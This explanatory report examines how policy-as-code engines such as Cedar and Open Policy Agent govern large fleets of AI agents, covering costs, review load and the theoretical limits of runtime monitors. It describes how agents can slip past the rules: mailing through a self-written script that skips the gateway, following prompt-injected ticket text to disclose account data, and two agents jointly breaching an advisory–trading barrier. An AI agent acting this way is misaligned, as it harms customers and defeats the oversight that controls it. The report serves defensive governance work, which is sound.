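# Can policy-as-code govern thousands of AI agents, and what can it not guarantee?

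## How policy-as-code governs an AI agent

Policy-as-code means writing an organisation's rules in a machine-readable language, keeping the files under version control, and having software apply them automatically. Engineers first used it to control changes to servers and cloud accounts. More recently, cloud companies have applied it to AI agents, which are programs that use a language model to choose actions and then carry them out, such as querying a customer database, issuing a refund or sending an email. An organisation may run thousands of agents (its fleet), far more than its staff could supervise action by action. Software can check each action against the coded rules before it happens, apply the same standard every time, and keep a record. How much control this gives depends on which actions are checked, which facts are available to the check, and whether the code matches the rule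 the organisation or its regulator intended.

### Agents, tools and the gap between them

NIST's *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), from the US standards agency, defines an AI agent system as at least one generative AI model together with scaffolding software that gives the model tools. The model by itself only produces text. To send an email, it writes a structured request, known as a tool call, with the name of the email tool and the arguments (recipient, subject, body, attachment), and the scaffolding carries the request out.

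*Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy, 2026) stresses that the model determines which actions to take, in what order and how many, during the task. Two runs of the same agent on the same task can therefore take different steps, anywhere from a handful to thousands of them. The paper calls the sequence of steps an agent has taken on a task so far its execution path. Since nobody can list the possible paths in advance, nobody can approve them before the agent runs, so control has to happen during the run.

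Policy-as-code can conveniently be applied between the model's text and the tool's action. AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* notes that a language model can affect the outside world only through software that invokes tools for it. An enforcement point holds each proposed action while a policy engine checks it against the coded rules. The engine returns allow, deny or escalate, where escalate means passing the action to a human for a decision. Most such systems start from default deny, which means the engine refuses any action that no rule allows.

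### From server settings to agents

Policy-as-code grew out of infrastructure-as-code, in which engineers describe servers, networks and permissions in files and software builds the systems from them. That let many more people change a company's infrastructure, including inexperienced people who could break it. In response, HashiCorp (2017), a maker of these tools, introduced Sentinel and presented it as the next phase after infrastructure-as-code. Customers would manage policies like application code, with version control, code review and automated tests. Sentinel's sample rules were simple, such as rejecting any cloud resource without a tag or any application requesting 500 MB of memory or more. Because Sentinel sat in the data path, it could block changes that broke a rule, but customers could also make a rule advisory.

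Open Policy Agent (OPA), an open-source engine, separates making a decision from enforcing it. A program that needs a decision sends OPA a structured description of the situation. OPA evaluates the description against rules written in its own language, Rego, and returns a result, which the program then acts on. The engine isn't specific to servers or networks, so it can also evaluate an agent's email.

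Amazon's cloud division, AWS, released Cedar, a narrower language for authorisation alone, according to its *Introducing Cedar, an open-source language for access control* (2023). Cedar has no loops and keeps no memory between requests, so other software can analyse a set of Cedar rules mathematically. Late in 2025 AWS gave Cedar to the Cloud Native Computing Foundation, an industry body for open-source cloud software, according to InfoQ's *AWS Open-Sources Dogwood, Extending Cedar to Govern Sequences of Agent Tool Calls* (2026). By then AWS had a use for Cedar in its AgentCore service, which places a gateway between agents and their tools and checks each call there against Cedar rules. This feature left preview on 3 March 2026, according to AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026).

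Microsoft instead built around existing engines. It argued that OPA and Cedar have no model of an agent's working cycle, and don't specify when to consult the engine, what facts to collect first or how to enforce the verdict. Its Agent Control Specification supplies those parts. It defines eight points in an agent's run where a check can take place, including just before the model receives its input and just before and after a tool call.

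### One action, step by step

Suppose an agent has finished a report and proposes to email it to an outside consultant. The model writes the tool call, and the enforcement point, here a gateway, holds the call before it reaches the email tool.

Next, software assembles the facts the engine will use to decide. A request in Cedar has four parts: the principal (who is asking), the action, the resource it affects, and a context record for everything else. Microsoft's specification defines a fuller record, which holds the tool's name and arguments, the tool's clearance and security labels, a snapshot of the session so far, and annotations, which are findings from classifiers or other models that have already inspected the content. The engine uses only this record, so it does not open the attachment or look up the consultant. If a rule depends on an earlier tool call or on an approval, the program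 that hosts the agent must put that fact into the snapshot.

The engine then evaluates the rules. In Cedar, each rule either permits or forbids. The engine denies a request if any forbidding rule matches it. Otherwise, it allows the request if at least one permitting rule matches and denies it if none does. The order of evaluation doesn't matter, so an engineer who adds a prohibition can be sure that no existing or future permission will override it.

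The enforcement point carries out the verdict, and the system logs it. With each decision, Cedar returns a list of the rules that determined it. The list is empty when the engine refuses a request only because no rule permitted it, so an auditor can tell that refusal from one caused by a rule forbidding the request. In *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore*, AWS promises a log of every enforcement decision. Kaptein and colleagues insist that the rules be deterministic so that an auditor can repeat the check. An auditor who has the agent's path, the proposed action and the organisation's recorded state at that moment must get the same result, whereas rerunning the model might produce a different action.

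### The customer-data rule

A company's handbook might include the rule that no agent may send customer data outside the company without human approval. An engineer might write that rule in Rego like this:

```
package outgoing_mail

default allow := false

allow if {
    input.action == "send_email"
    not blocked
}

blocked if {
    input.recipient_domain != "ourcompany.example"
    input.file.label == "customer"
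    not input.approval.granted
}
```

The "default" line sets default deny. The "allow" rule permits any email unless "blocked" is true, which requires all three of its conditions: the recipient's domain is not the company's own, the attached file carries the label "customer", and no approval is on record. A real rule would be only slightly more complex. Microsoft illustrates its specification with an email agent that must not write to external recipients. There, too, a Rego rule reads the tool's arguments and returns deny before the call runs.

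Here are four attempts to get the same customers' details to the same outside address. No human has approved any of them.

| What the agent does | What the engine receives | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Attaches the customer file, correctly labelled | Outside domain, label "customer", no approval | Deny |
| Attaches the same file, its label missing | Outside domain, no label, no approval | Allow |
| Pastes a summary of the file into the message | Outside domain, no file, no approval | Allow |
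| Runs a script that contacts a mail server directly | Nothing | No check |

When the file is labelled, the system follows the handbook. All three lines of "blocked" are true, "allow" fails, and the default applies. If somebody approves the email and the approval reaches the record, the same call will pass.

The unlabelled file gets out because of how Rego treats missing information. In Open Policy Agent, a reference to a value that does not exist returns "undefined", and a rule with an undefined line does not hold. So "blocked" does not hold, and "allow" does. Default deny does not stop the email, because it covers only actions that no rule allows, and here a rule allowed it. The line about approval, however, tests for the absence of a granted approval, so if the approval record is missing, the engine refuses. Missing information can therefore lead the engine to allow or refuse an action,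 depending on how the author wrote the line.

Cedar produces a similar result in a different way. It skips any rule that produces an error, including one that reads an attribute missing from the data. If the skipped rule forbids the email and another rule permits email in general, the email goes out. The designers considered refusing every request on which a rule failed, but decided against it because adding one faulty rule to an application with 100 working rules might make it refuse everything. The application can still read the error report that comes with the decision and refuse the request itself, but only if its developers knew to write that step.

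An author can instead permit outside email only when the attached file has the label "public". This test blocks the unlabelled file, but it also blocks every harmless file that nobody has labelled and, unless the author adds another rule, every ordinary message with no attachment. The last two are false blocks, meaning refusals of actions that the written rule, properly read, allows.

The pasted summary is a different failure. The record is complete, since the message has no file attached, but the code tests only the label on a file, while the handbook forbids sending customer data in any form. The code therefore allows an action that the written rule forbids, which is a missed violation. One repair is a path-dependent rule, whose verdict on an action depends on earlier steps. Kaptein and colleagues give one that raises the violation score of any message sent outside the company according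 to the most sensitive data the agent has accessed. It would catch the summary, but depending on where the company sets the threshold, it might also stop the agent from telling the consultant that Tuesday's meeting has moved.

An agent that can write and run code may write its own script for sending mail. If that script can reach a mail server directly, the call never passes the enforcement point, so the engine never checks it against the coded rule and the log has no entry for it.

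### What a guarantee needs

The company can promise that no agent sends customer data out without approval only if four conditions hold. The enforcement point must intercept every action, the facts given to the rule must be true, the engine must apply the rule correctly, and the coded rule must produce the outcomes that the author of the written rule intended. This report calls the last condition fidelity. The script avoids interception, the missing label gives the rule false facts, and the summary shows a lack of fidelity, but none of the attempts depends on a faulty engine.

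That is probably no accident, because the evidence is strongest for the engine. AWS reports that it has used automated reasoning to prove that Cedar's decision procedure denies by default, lets prohibitions override permissions, and reaches the same decision whatever order the policies are in. The proofs apply to a formal model of the engine. AWS tests extensively that the software customers run matches this model, which is weaker than proof but much more than most business software gets.

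Interception depends on how a company has set up its systems. AWS claims enforcement for all tool traffic routed through its gateway, which excludes traffic that takes another route. Kaptein and colleagues call interception "an architectural assumption, not a proven invariant". They consider agents that rewrite their own capabilities an emerging concern, because most agents companies had deployed by early 2026 could not run code freely. Agents that can run code freely need controls outside the policy language. If the agent's environment has no network route to any mail server, and only the gateway holds the credentials for the email tool, any script the agent writes to send email without going through the gateway will fail.

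AWS distinguishes between verified inputs to a policy and inputs the model supplies. One of its sample rules permits a bulk discount only for Platinum customers who order at least 50 items. The customer's tier comes from a signed identity token, which the model cannot alter, while the order quantity comes from the tool call, which the model wrote. The rule can limit the quantity to permitted values, but it cannot check whether the customer asked for 50 items or the model made the number up.

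In the email example, the policy can safely rely on the recipient's domain, even though the model wrote it, as long as the gateway derives the domain from the exact address the tool will use. A field in which the model declared that a file contained no customer data would be very weak evidence. That label should come from the system that stores the file, and the approval should come from the system in which a person gave it. The approval should also be for this particular email. The code as written tests only whether some approval exists, so if the host leaves an old one in the snapshot, approval of Monday's email would also allow Friday's. AWS's *Temporal policies* gives a stricter rule, which permits a sale of shares only if an approval within the previous hour names the same stock and number of shares. Such rules rely on a history of the agent's calls, which then needs protection too.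 InfoQ concludes that "the policies mean nothing" without a reliable event log, and its requirements include authenticated events and trusted timestamps.

Fidelity is the hardest of the four to test, because the intention behind a rule exists only in people's heads and in prose. Software can find some mistakes. Cedar's analysis tool will flag a rule that requires a customer to be both Gold and Platinum, which is impossible, or one that grants a discount on orders of 100 or more and also on orders below 100, which covers every order. But the tool checks the code only against itself, so it would find nothing wrong with the customer-data rule, which is consistent and lets the summary through.

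Other gaps arise because a coded rule has to use stand-ins for the concepts in the written rule. "Outside the company" became a test on a domain name, which will wrongly block emails to staff at a subsidiary with its own domain and let a freelance contractor with a company address receive customer files without anyone's approval. "Customer data" became a label, though the phrase has what legal theorists call open texture, meaning that its application to new cases is unsettled. Two careful readers might disagree about whether an average over a dozen customers counts as customer data. If the handbook also required somebody to notify the privacy officer within an hour of each approved email, the code above would have no place for that requirement. It would be an obligation, a duty that arises after the engine has allowed the action.

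A supplier can vouch for its engine and, to a limited extent, its gateway, but the customer is responsible for the labels, the approvals and the wording of the rule.

### An instruction in the prompt

A much easier way to give an agent the handbook's rule is to type it into the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before any request. Kaptein and colleagues discuss a nearly identical case, in which an agent is instructed to "never send emails containing customer data without approval". The instruction makes the agent less likely to send such an email, but no mechanism stops the email if the model proposes it anyway.

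The model may propose it by mistake or because someone has manipulated it. Microsoft points out that the instruction reaches the model in the same stream as user messages, retrieved documents and tool results, any of which may contain an attacker's text. Kaptein and his co-authors describe a customer service agent that opens a support ticket, finds instructions planted there, and follows them by disclosing account data. This technique is called prompt injection, and it is one reason AWS advises customers to treat the model as an untrusted actor. The planted text doesn't affect the Rego rule in this way, because the rule receives only a domain, a label and an approval field. An attacker would have to falsify one of those fields or bypass the gateway.

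A rule in code has this advantage only because of where it is checked. A developer could keep the same Rego rule and tell the agent, in its prompt, to consult the policy engine before sending anything. Kaptein and colleagues call that voluntary compliance, because the agent can skip the call. Compliance is enforced when the scaffolding cannot send the email without a verdict from the engine. Checks written into the agent's own program fall in between. AWS says they are more robust than prompts but hard to audit when scattered across many tools and services. An agent that can write code may also be able to bypass them.

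The prompt has one advantage, which is that the model reads the email. A model with the handbook's sentence in its instructions may well decline to paste the summary, while the coded rule above will let it through every time. Kaptein and colleagues therefore recommend keeping prompts, access controls, content filters and human approval alongside runtime checks. Some products now combine a reading of the content with a coded rule. Microsoft's annotations can include a language model's judgement, and AWS lets a rule use a content-safety score when evaluating a call. A company could similarly refuse any outside email that a classifier scores above, say, 0.8 for customer data. The engine would apply that threshold without exception, but the score is a model's estimate and will sometimes be wrong.

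## Why coded rules are expected to scale, and which costs still grow

Gourab Basu, head of engineering at the software firm meshIQ, says in Help Net Security's *What happens when AI agent governance is missing at scale* (2026) that a team with ten agents may still know which agents can reach which systems, and can make up for missing controls by hand. In his experience, a company that grows to a thousand agents first loses confidence that the same rules govern every change to its main business records. He wants software to check each action before it reaches those records.

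Other firms make the same case. Kyndryl (2026), an IT services company, launched a policy-as-code product in February, promising that customers could scale up their use of agents even in heavily regulated industries. TechTarget's *How governance as code controls AI agent risk* argues that weekly review meetings are too slow for agents that call tools and trigger other systems in milliseconds. Microsoft now presents written policy and runtime enforcement as parts of one system, according to InfoQ's *Microsoft Moves AI Governance from Policy to Runtime Enforcement* (2026).

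The full argument that coded rules scale assumes that a check takes so little computing time that a company can run one on every action. It also assumes that one rule covers every agent, so an engineer writes it only once, and that the company can test a rule before releasing it. Few actions can need a person's judgement, and the company must know about all its agents and have connected them to the policy engine. If all of this is true, a company that doubles its number of agents needs more computing power and very little else.

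Most of the people who argue that coded rules will scale have something to sell. TechTarget cites a Forrester forecast that spending on off-the-shelf AI governance software will reach $15.8 billion by 2030, more than four times the 2024 figure. Kyndryl's announcement gives no measured results for its product, and its claim that the product eliminates the impact of agents' hallucinations goes too far. For example, Basu describes a rule that approves refunds below $100 automatically and holds larger ones for a person to review. An agent that hallucinates a complaint and refunds $90 to the wrong customer still complies with that rule.

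### What a check costs

A hypothetical company with 5,000 agents, each taking 200 actions a day, would need its policy engine to make 1 million decisions a day, or about 12 a second on average.

Cutler, Disselkoen and colleagues (2024), in *Cedar*, timed AWS's policy language against Rego, the language of Open Policy Agent, and OpenFGA, which bases permissions on relationships such as membership of a team. They wrote the same permissions in all three languages for a document-sharing service, a code-hosting service and a to-do list. They then generated random users and data and sent 100,000 random requests for each size of data set, making sure that the engines gave the same answers. For document sharing, they report these times in microseconds (millionths of a second):

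| Engine | Median, 5 of each item | Median, 50 of each item | 99th percentile, 5 to 50 of each item |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | 4 | 5 | under 10 throughout |
| OpenFGA | 89 | 219 | 283 to 3,012 |
| Rego | 76 | 676 | 391 to 1,933 |

The items are users, groups, documents and folders. The last column shows the time within which 99% of requests finished. Averaged over all sizes, Cedar's median was 28.7 to 35.2 times faster than OpenFGA's and 42.8 to 80.8 times faster than Rego's, depending on the application.

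Most of the paper's authors worked at AWS, and the examples suit Cedar. They rely on inherited membership, where a user belongs to a group inside another group. Cedar and OpenFGA have this built in, but a Rego author has to search the graph of groups or have the application compute the memberships in advance. Computing them in advance greatly improves Rego's scaling, according to the paper. OpenFGA ran with an in-memory data store that its developers intend mainly for debugging. The customer-data rule for outgoing email involves no groups, so these ratios are weak evidence of how the engines would compare on it.

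For the invented company, the choice of engine hardly matters. A million decisions a day would take about 11 minutes of computing at Rego's slowest median and five seconds at Cedar's. But those figures cover only the decision itself, with all rules and data in memory on one Amazon server. They exclude the time to load data, parse rules and handle web requests.

*Deontic Policies for Runtime Governance of Agentic AI Systems* (Joshi, Finin and colleagues, 2026) timed more of the process. Its prototype, AgenticRei, returned each decision in under 10 milliseconds, including any lookup of obligations. The query took less than one millisecond, and web-request overhead accounted for the rest. At 10 milliseconds each, a million decisions spread over a day would take about 2.8 hours of computing.

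The paper describes these measurements as preliminary. Everything ran on a single host, so no request crossed a real network. The prototype also simulated credential checks by matching the issuer's name against a trusted list instead of verifying a cryptographic signature. A production system would have to fetch facts from elsewhere, such as a file's label or a manager's approval, and a slow approvals database could easily take longer to respond than the engine takes to decide. The system would probably run several copies of the engine and have to keep them on the same version of the rules. Demand would also be uneven, and requests would queue if half the fleet started work at nine on Monday.

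A single-host timing also leaves out the effect of failures. AgenticRei turns every internal failure, including a timeout, into a refusal. That is a sensible default for one action, but an overloaded engine would refuse legitimate work across the whole fleet.

Checks would still take little computing time even if the measured times were much too low. If each decision took 100 milliseconds, each agent would wait a total of 20 seconds a day, and the company would need about 28 hours of computing a day, which two ordinary processors could supply.

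### One rule for every agent

Patrick Gormley, who leads Kyndryl's data science and AI consulting, says in ITPro's *Kyndryl wants to help enterprises keep AI agents in line* that enforcing rules in software helps eliminate human errors, such as interpreting a regulation inconsistently. Cutler and colleagues explain that when each application contains its own permission checks, adding a new user role means editing code in several places, and each edit can introduce a mistake. If the applications share a rule, an engineer only has to edit it once.

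This works well for rules that are the same for everyone. Joshi and colleagues give the example of a ban on reading protected health information. In AgenticRei, a policy writer states the ban once for the general category, and the engine loads a classification of record types. If somebody adds "genetic test result" as a kind of health information, the ban covers it at once. With a plain list of record types, a missing type would have no protection until someone noticed. But somebody still has to maintain the classification, and the ban won't cover a record filed under the wrong heading.

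Many rules differ between agents. *Governing Tens of Thousands of AI Agents*, from Aryaka, a company that sells such controls, gives three examples: a developer's assistant may handle source code but must not reveal access keys, a finance assistant needs strict checks on account numbers, and an assistant that talks to customers needs a check on tone. Aryaka estimates that a business with 10,000 agents and 20 user groups could have tens of thousands of policy variations. The estimate is illustrative and doesn't come from customer records, but it is unusual for a seller to concede that policies could multiply this much.

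Aryaka's remedy is to break the rules into small, reusable sets. A top-level rule sends any request from the finance department to the finance rules, which send expense agents to a further set, and the first matching rule decides. An engineer can trace each decision along a single path. But the order of the rules matters. If the finance rules end by allowing everything they haven't mentioned, as they do in Aryaka's example, a company-wide ban placed further down the top-level list would never apply to finance. The ban would apply wherever the engineer put it in Cedar, where a prohibition overrides any permission.

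The size of the rule set therefore depends more on the variety of agents than on their number. Four thousand copies of one customer-service agent can share a single set of rules, but 4,000 agents that employees built for themselves may need hundreds of sets. As an invented example, suppose the company has 400 rule variants and somebody spends two hours on each twice a year, for a total of 1,600 hours, or about one full-time job. If each of the 5,000 agents had its own variant, the same upkeep would take 20,000 hours, or about 12 full-time jobs.

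Exceptions add to this work. Joshi and colleagues describe an organisation that bans the export of any dataset, a project whose members may export one particular dataset, and a regulator's override for legal subpoenas. Each rule is reasonable, but somebody has to decide which takes precedence, record why, and remove exceptions that are no longer needed. They list writing and maintaining rules at scale among their open problems, because it requires expertise in both governance and formal logic. In *Machine-readable governance*, the ODI, a non-profit organisation concerned with data, announced a project in September 2026 that will examine the more basic question of whether static rules still suit agents that can switch context in seconds. The project has no results yet.

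A large rule set need not slow the engine much. Cutler and colleagues tested a version of their examples with a separate rule for each permission, so the number of rules grew with the square of the number of users and documents. Cedar slowed badly when it evaluated every rule. When it first selected only the rules that named the user or the document in the request, it ran 10 to 18 times faster on average, at a speed comparable to the original version with few rules. The engine can skip a rule only if the rule names its user or resource up front, so the speedup depends on how the rules are written.

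### Testing a change before release

A company can test coded rules more thoroughly than a handbook. Cutler and colleagues describe an engineer who tidies up the rules for the to-do list application. One rule lets every user create lists and see the lists they own, and another forbids interns to create lists. The engineer merges the two rules into one and, by mistake, also stops interns from seeing their own lists. Cedar's analysis tool translates both versions into logical formulas and searches for any request on which they disagree. Here it finds an intern's request to see his own lists, which the old rules allow and the new ones refuse.

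An ordinary test suite would catch this only if somebody had thought to test that case. The analysis covers every request that fits the application's description of its data, and it took 75 milliseconds on average in the paper's trials, which covered only three small applications. Rego has no equivalent because it belongs to a family of languages for which no algorithm can decide, in every case, whether two programs agree. Its users have to rely on test cases.

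Comparing two versions of the rules shows only the effects of the change, so it won't reveal a gap that both versions share, such as the one for pasted summaries.

### When a shared rule is wrong

When one rule governs the whole fleet, a mistake in it affects every agent at once. Suppose the records team renames the file label "customer" to "client". The email rule still checks for "customer", finds no match, and allows all 5,000 agents to send customer files to outsiders, even though the engine is working correctly. With human reviewers, one person might misunderstand the new label while others get it right.

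Cedar skips rules that produce errors (*How We Built Cedar*, 2024), so a faulty prohibition would stop protecting the entire company in the same minute. Cedar's validator catches most errors of this kind, such as a reference to a field that doesn't exist, by comparing rules with a description of the application's data. It would not catch the renamed label, because the field still exists and still contains text, just a different word.

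A faulty change to any shared program can affect everyone who uses it, so software engineers release changes in stages. They might send a new rule to perhaps 1% of agents on the first day and widen the release if nothing goes wrong. If something does, they can restore the previous rule from version control within minutes. AgenticRei also stores a fingerprint of the current rule base with each decision, so an auditor could later find every action that the engine allowed under a faulty version. It would be hard for a company to compile a similar list of the decisions made by badly trained reviewers.

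This answer is convincing for rules that refuse too much, because people whose agents have stopped working complain quickly and the engineer rolls back the rule. A rule that allows too much produces no complaints. Suppose the fleet sends 20,000 outside emails a day and a new rule wrongly allows 1 in 1,000 of them. A trial on 1% of agents would let through one bad email every five days, and the team would probably notice nothing unusual and continue the release. After full release, the fleet would send 20 bad emails a day, and rolling back the rule would not recall those already sent. Staging would not catch the renamed label either, because nobody released a new rule.

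Replaying old requests is a better check for silent faults. An engineer can run yesterday's million requests through both versions of a rule and read every case where the verdicts differ. At 10 milliseconds a decision, each version takes under three hours. Keeping the requests is difficult, however. AgenticRei's log records the names of the facts the engine used but not their values, and AgenticRei acknowledges that reproducing a decision in full would need more. A complete log would contain the recipients and contents of the fleet's emails, so it would need protecting too.

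### How much work reaches people

Suppose the invented company's rules escalate 0.5% of actions, or 5,000 requests a day, one for each agent. If a reviewer spends five minutes on each request, review takes about 417 hours a day, which is full-time work for 52 people on eight-hour shifts. If the agents also run at weekends and the reviewers work a five-day week, the company needs about 73 reviewers.

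The inputs are invented, and the result changes in proportion to them. The company would need about 10 reviewers a day at an escalation rate of 0.1%, and 208 at 2%. The gap in speed between people and software doesn't change much. One five-minute review takes as long as 30,000 checks at 10 milliseconds each, so the cost of running the fleet depends far more on the escalation rate than on the speed of the policy engine.

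The engine also allows some violations by mistake, and nobody reviews them because they never enter the queue. If the company misses one violation in every 100,000 decisions, it misses 10 a day, or 3,650 a year. A team that checked 1,000 random actions a day would expect to find one violation every 100 days, and at five minutes an action, it would need about 10 people. How much this matters depends on the violations, since ten emails that mention a customer's first name are a nuisance, while ten that attach the customer database could be ruinous.

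A company can shorten an overlong queue by changing the rule. If half of all escalations are refunds between $100 and $200, raising Basu's threshold to $200 removes half the work. Joshi and colleagues describe this pattern in financial services as "authority creep". A firm starts an agent as a cautious pilot, then gradually relaxes its confirmation requirements until the agent has far more power than anyone decided to give it. They propose putting the threshold in the coded policy, so that raising it becomes a recorded change that somebody must authorise. The record would show who raised the limit, but the people authorising the change would still be under pressure to shorten the queue.

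Kaptein and colleagues, two of whom work at the company Kyvvu, call human approval "unscalable" when nothing limits what reaches the reviewer. They worry that a reviewer with too much context to read and too little time will simply approve. They add that an attacker may lead an agent to the approval stage through a series of harmless-looking steps, so that the reviewer sees only the last one. They would keep human approval but have a policy decide when to ask for it and what the reviewer sees. Sellers also keep people in the process. Kyndryl, for example, says on its product page that human analysts govern AI decisions and exceptions.

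### Whether reviewers keep pace

This report's best evidence on overloaded reviewers concerns code review, in which a colleague reads a programmer's change before it becomes part of the product. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines a mid-sized software company whose chief technology officer asked engineers in June 2025 to double their output with AI. It covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests, or proposed code changes, from January 2024 to April 2026.

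By the end, the company's developers were producing 3.1 times as many pull requests as in early 2025. The number of people reviewing them had grown only 1.5 times, so the load on each reviewer had doubled. Review changed as follows:

| Share of pull requests with | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| At least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
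| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

When the volume of changes tripled, human reviewers handled more than twice as many as before. The typical reviewer still commented on about three changes a month but approved roughly twice as many without comment. Changes labelled as AI-written also took about 20% longer than others to get from first human review to acceptance, after adjusting for size.

It isn't clear that the product suffered. The share of changes that undid earlier ones stayed flat, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. The paper treats this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but warns that its measures miss outages and code that becomes harder to maintain. Many of the old reviews may have added little, or the harm may take longer to appear.

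The company's experience applies only partly to escalated actions. It initially sent nearly every change to a person, whereas a policy engine escalates only some actions. A team can also undo a bad code change the next day, but can rarely undo an email to the wrong recipient. And the company filled the gap with AI reviewers, whose verdicts are the kind of estimates that coded rules are supposed to avoid. Still, as the queue grew, the human reviewers approved more changes and commented on a smaller share, much as Kaptein and his co-authors fear. He and colleagues advise companies to set targets for the coverage and depth of review, and to decide in advance which changes can go ahead without a person. A company with escalated actions could do the same and also record how long its reviewers spend on each action.

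### Connecting the agents

A shared rule governs only agents whose actions pass through an enforcement point. The consultancy BCG says that a company often runs dozens of software platforms, each with several agents, and that employees now build agents too. It recommends listing every agent in a central register when it goes live and blocking unregistered agents from calling company systems.

That control can stop an undeclared agent if the agent tries to use a connected system. It would miss an agent that works in an employee's browser, copies text from the screen and posts it to an outside website. *Agentic AI Governance Frameworks & Models*, from the security vendor Akamai, likewise warns that an incomplete inventory leaves blind spots in enforcement.

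The work of connecting agents grows with the number of platforms and tools. BCG offers agent templates with built-in identity, logging and policy checks. It says they cut set-up time from weeks to a day, but publishes no measurements. In its example, a drug company with hundreds of agents planned a 12-month programme to bring its platforms under common control. BCG considers adoption the hardest part because platform teams are used to making their own rules.

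### What doubling the fleet does

Suppose the invented company grows from 5,000 agents to 10,000, with everything else as before.

| Cost | Grows with | 5,000 agents | 10,000 agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engine time, at 10 ms a check | Actions | 2.8 hours a day | 5.6 hours a day |
| Reviewers, at 0.5% escalated | Escalated actions | 52 | 104 |
| Missed violations, at 1 in 100,000 | Actions | 10 a day | 20 a day |
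| Rule upkeep, at 4 hours a year per variant | Variants and exceptions | 1 person | 1 if the new agents are copies, 2 if variety doubles |
| Possible pairs of agents | Square of the fleet | 12.5 million | 50 million |

A group of 5,000 agents has 12,497,500 possible pairs. Each agent could interact with 4,999 others, so the total comes from multiplying 5,000 by 4,999 and halving the result to avoid counting each pair twice.

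AgenticRei puts messages between agents through the same check as tool calls, so engine time grows with the number of messages, not the number of agent pairs. Most pairs will never exchange a message. Policy authors can also write rules for groups of agents. With 20 groups, they have only 190 pairs of different groups to consider.

Pairs matter more when a company wants to know which combinations of agents could cause harm. Kaptein and colleagues give the example of a bank that must keep its advisory and trading businesses apart. An advisory agent reads about a pending deal, then asks a trading agent for help. Together they pass information between the two businesses, although each has stayed within its own permissions. The engine needs a record of what both agents have done to catch this, and somebody has to think of the combination to foresee it. Testing every pair in a fleet of 5,000 agents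 automatically, at one second per pair, would take 145 days on a single machine. Some harmful combinations may require three agents, and the same fleet contains about 20.8 billion sets of three.

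## What theory says a runtime check can and cannot enforce

A faster policy engine can check more actions, but speed doesn't change which rules it can enforce. Schneider (2000) showed in *Enforceable Security Policies* that monitors that follow a program step by step and stop it when it is about to break a rule can enforce only safety properties, which are rules of the form "this bad thing never happens". A policy engine that returns allow or deny is a monitor of this kind, as are firewalls and most operating system protections.

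### What stopping a run can achieve

Such a monitor has only the steps the program has taken and the step it is about to take. It has no information about what the program would do with other inputs, or what it will do next. Schneider derives three requirements from this. An enforceable rule must judge each run on its own, without comparing it with other runs. No later step may repair a breach, because the program might stop before reaching the repair. And every run that breaks the rule must break it at some definite step, or the monitor would never have a moment to act. If σ is a run and σ[..i] is its first i steps, a safety property is a rule for which:

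```
σ breaks the rule  ⇒  for some i, every run that begins with σ[..i] breaks it
```

The customer-data rule passes this test. A run breaks it the moment the agent sends an unapproved email containing customer data, and nothing the agent does afterwards can take the email back.

Schneider's example bars a program from sending messages once it has read a file. The monitor starts in the state "no file read", where it permits everything. It moves to the state "file read" at the first read, and if the program then tries to send a message, the monitor stops it. A rule can therefore be path-dependent and still be enforceable. Basin and colleagues (2012) also classify history-based access control as enforceable.

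A company can also enforce several safety properties at once. If it uses ten monitors together, a run continues only while all ten accept it, so all ten rules hold. A monitor that enforces a stricter rule than the intended one also enforces the intended one. Schneider warns that the stricter rule may forbid too much, since the strictest possible rule forbids everything.

Rules that require something to happen are harder to enforce. For example, an agent might have to eventually tell each customer the outcome of a complaint. The agent could always do so later, so the monitor never has a reason to step in, and stopping the agent would only ensure that the customer is never told. In Schneider's example of a shop, a monitor can prevent a seller who has taken payment from doing anything except serve the customer, but it can't prevent the seller from doing nothing.

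Adding a deadline such as "within an hour" makes a rule a safety property, because a breach then happens at a definite moment. But a monitor still can't enforce the deadline, because it can stop the program but not the clock. A policy engine could report at minute 61 that nobody had notified the privacy officer about an approved email, but it could not have prevented the lapse by refusing an action. Schneider points out that a monitor can enforce a deadline measured in the program's own steps instead of seconds, because a stopped program takes no more steps.

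### Holding back and adding actions

Ligatti, Bauer and Walker (2005), in *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors*, studied a stronger kind of monitor, which can suppress actions that a program attempts and insert others. It can hold an action back while reporting to the program that it succeeded, then release the action once the whole sequence complies. Databases handle transactions in much the same way.

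Theorists require a monitor to be sound, meaning that everything it allows through obeys the rule, and transparent, meaning that it leaves compliant runs unchanged. A monitor that refuses everything is sound but not transparent.

Suppose an agent that changes a customer's account must also write an audit entry. Between the change and the entry, the run violates this policy. A monitor that can only stop the program would have to refuse the change, even if the agent was about to write the entry. A monitor that can delay actions holds the change until the agent tries to write the entry, then carries out both. If the agent crashes before then, the account stays as it was.

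Ligatti and his co-authors prove that this method works for a class of rules called infinite renewal properties, if a program can check whether any finite run complies and if doing nothing counts as compliance. Under such a rule, a run that continues forever complies exactly when it returns to compliance again and again. The class includes every safety property and the audit rule, but not a rule that the program must eventually close every file it opens. A program might always open the next file before closing the last, so that it eventually closes each file but never has them all closed.

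The method also works only for actions that can wait. Ligatti and colleagues give email as a counterexample. A monitor can't simulate sending a message, wait for the reply, check what the program does with it, and then decide whether to send the message. Some other actions have a different effect if delayed, and some need secret keys that the monitor lacks. So a company can enforce the audit rule in its own databases, where it can delay a change and then discard it if necessary. It could also hold an agent's emails in an outbox until the end of a task, but only if the agent doesn't need the replies to finish.

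### Why information flow is different

The customer-data rule controls the act of sending. A privacy officer might also want outsiders to learn nothing about customers from anything the agent writes. *Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) explains why no monitor can decide whether this holds by looking at one run at a time.

Clarkson and Schneider describe a program that chooses unpredictably whether to print 0, 1 or the value of a secret bit. It can print 0 or 1 whatever the secret is, so it meets a policy that the possible outputs must not depend on the secret. A second program always prints the secret bit, which breaks the policy. Yet the first program could have produced every run of the second, so a monitor that accepts all runs of the first must also accept all runs of the second. The programs differ in the whole set of runs each can produce, and Clarkson and Schneider call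 a requirement on such a set a hyperproperty. Another example is a requirement that the average response time across all runs be under a second, because whether a slow reply is acceptable depends on how fast the others were.

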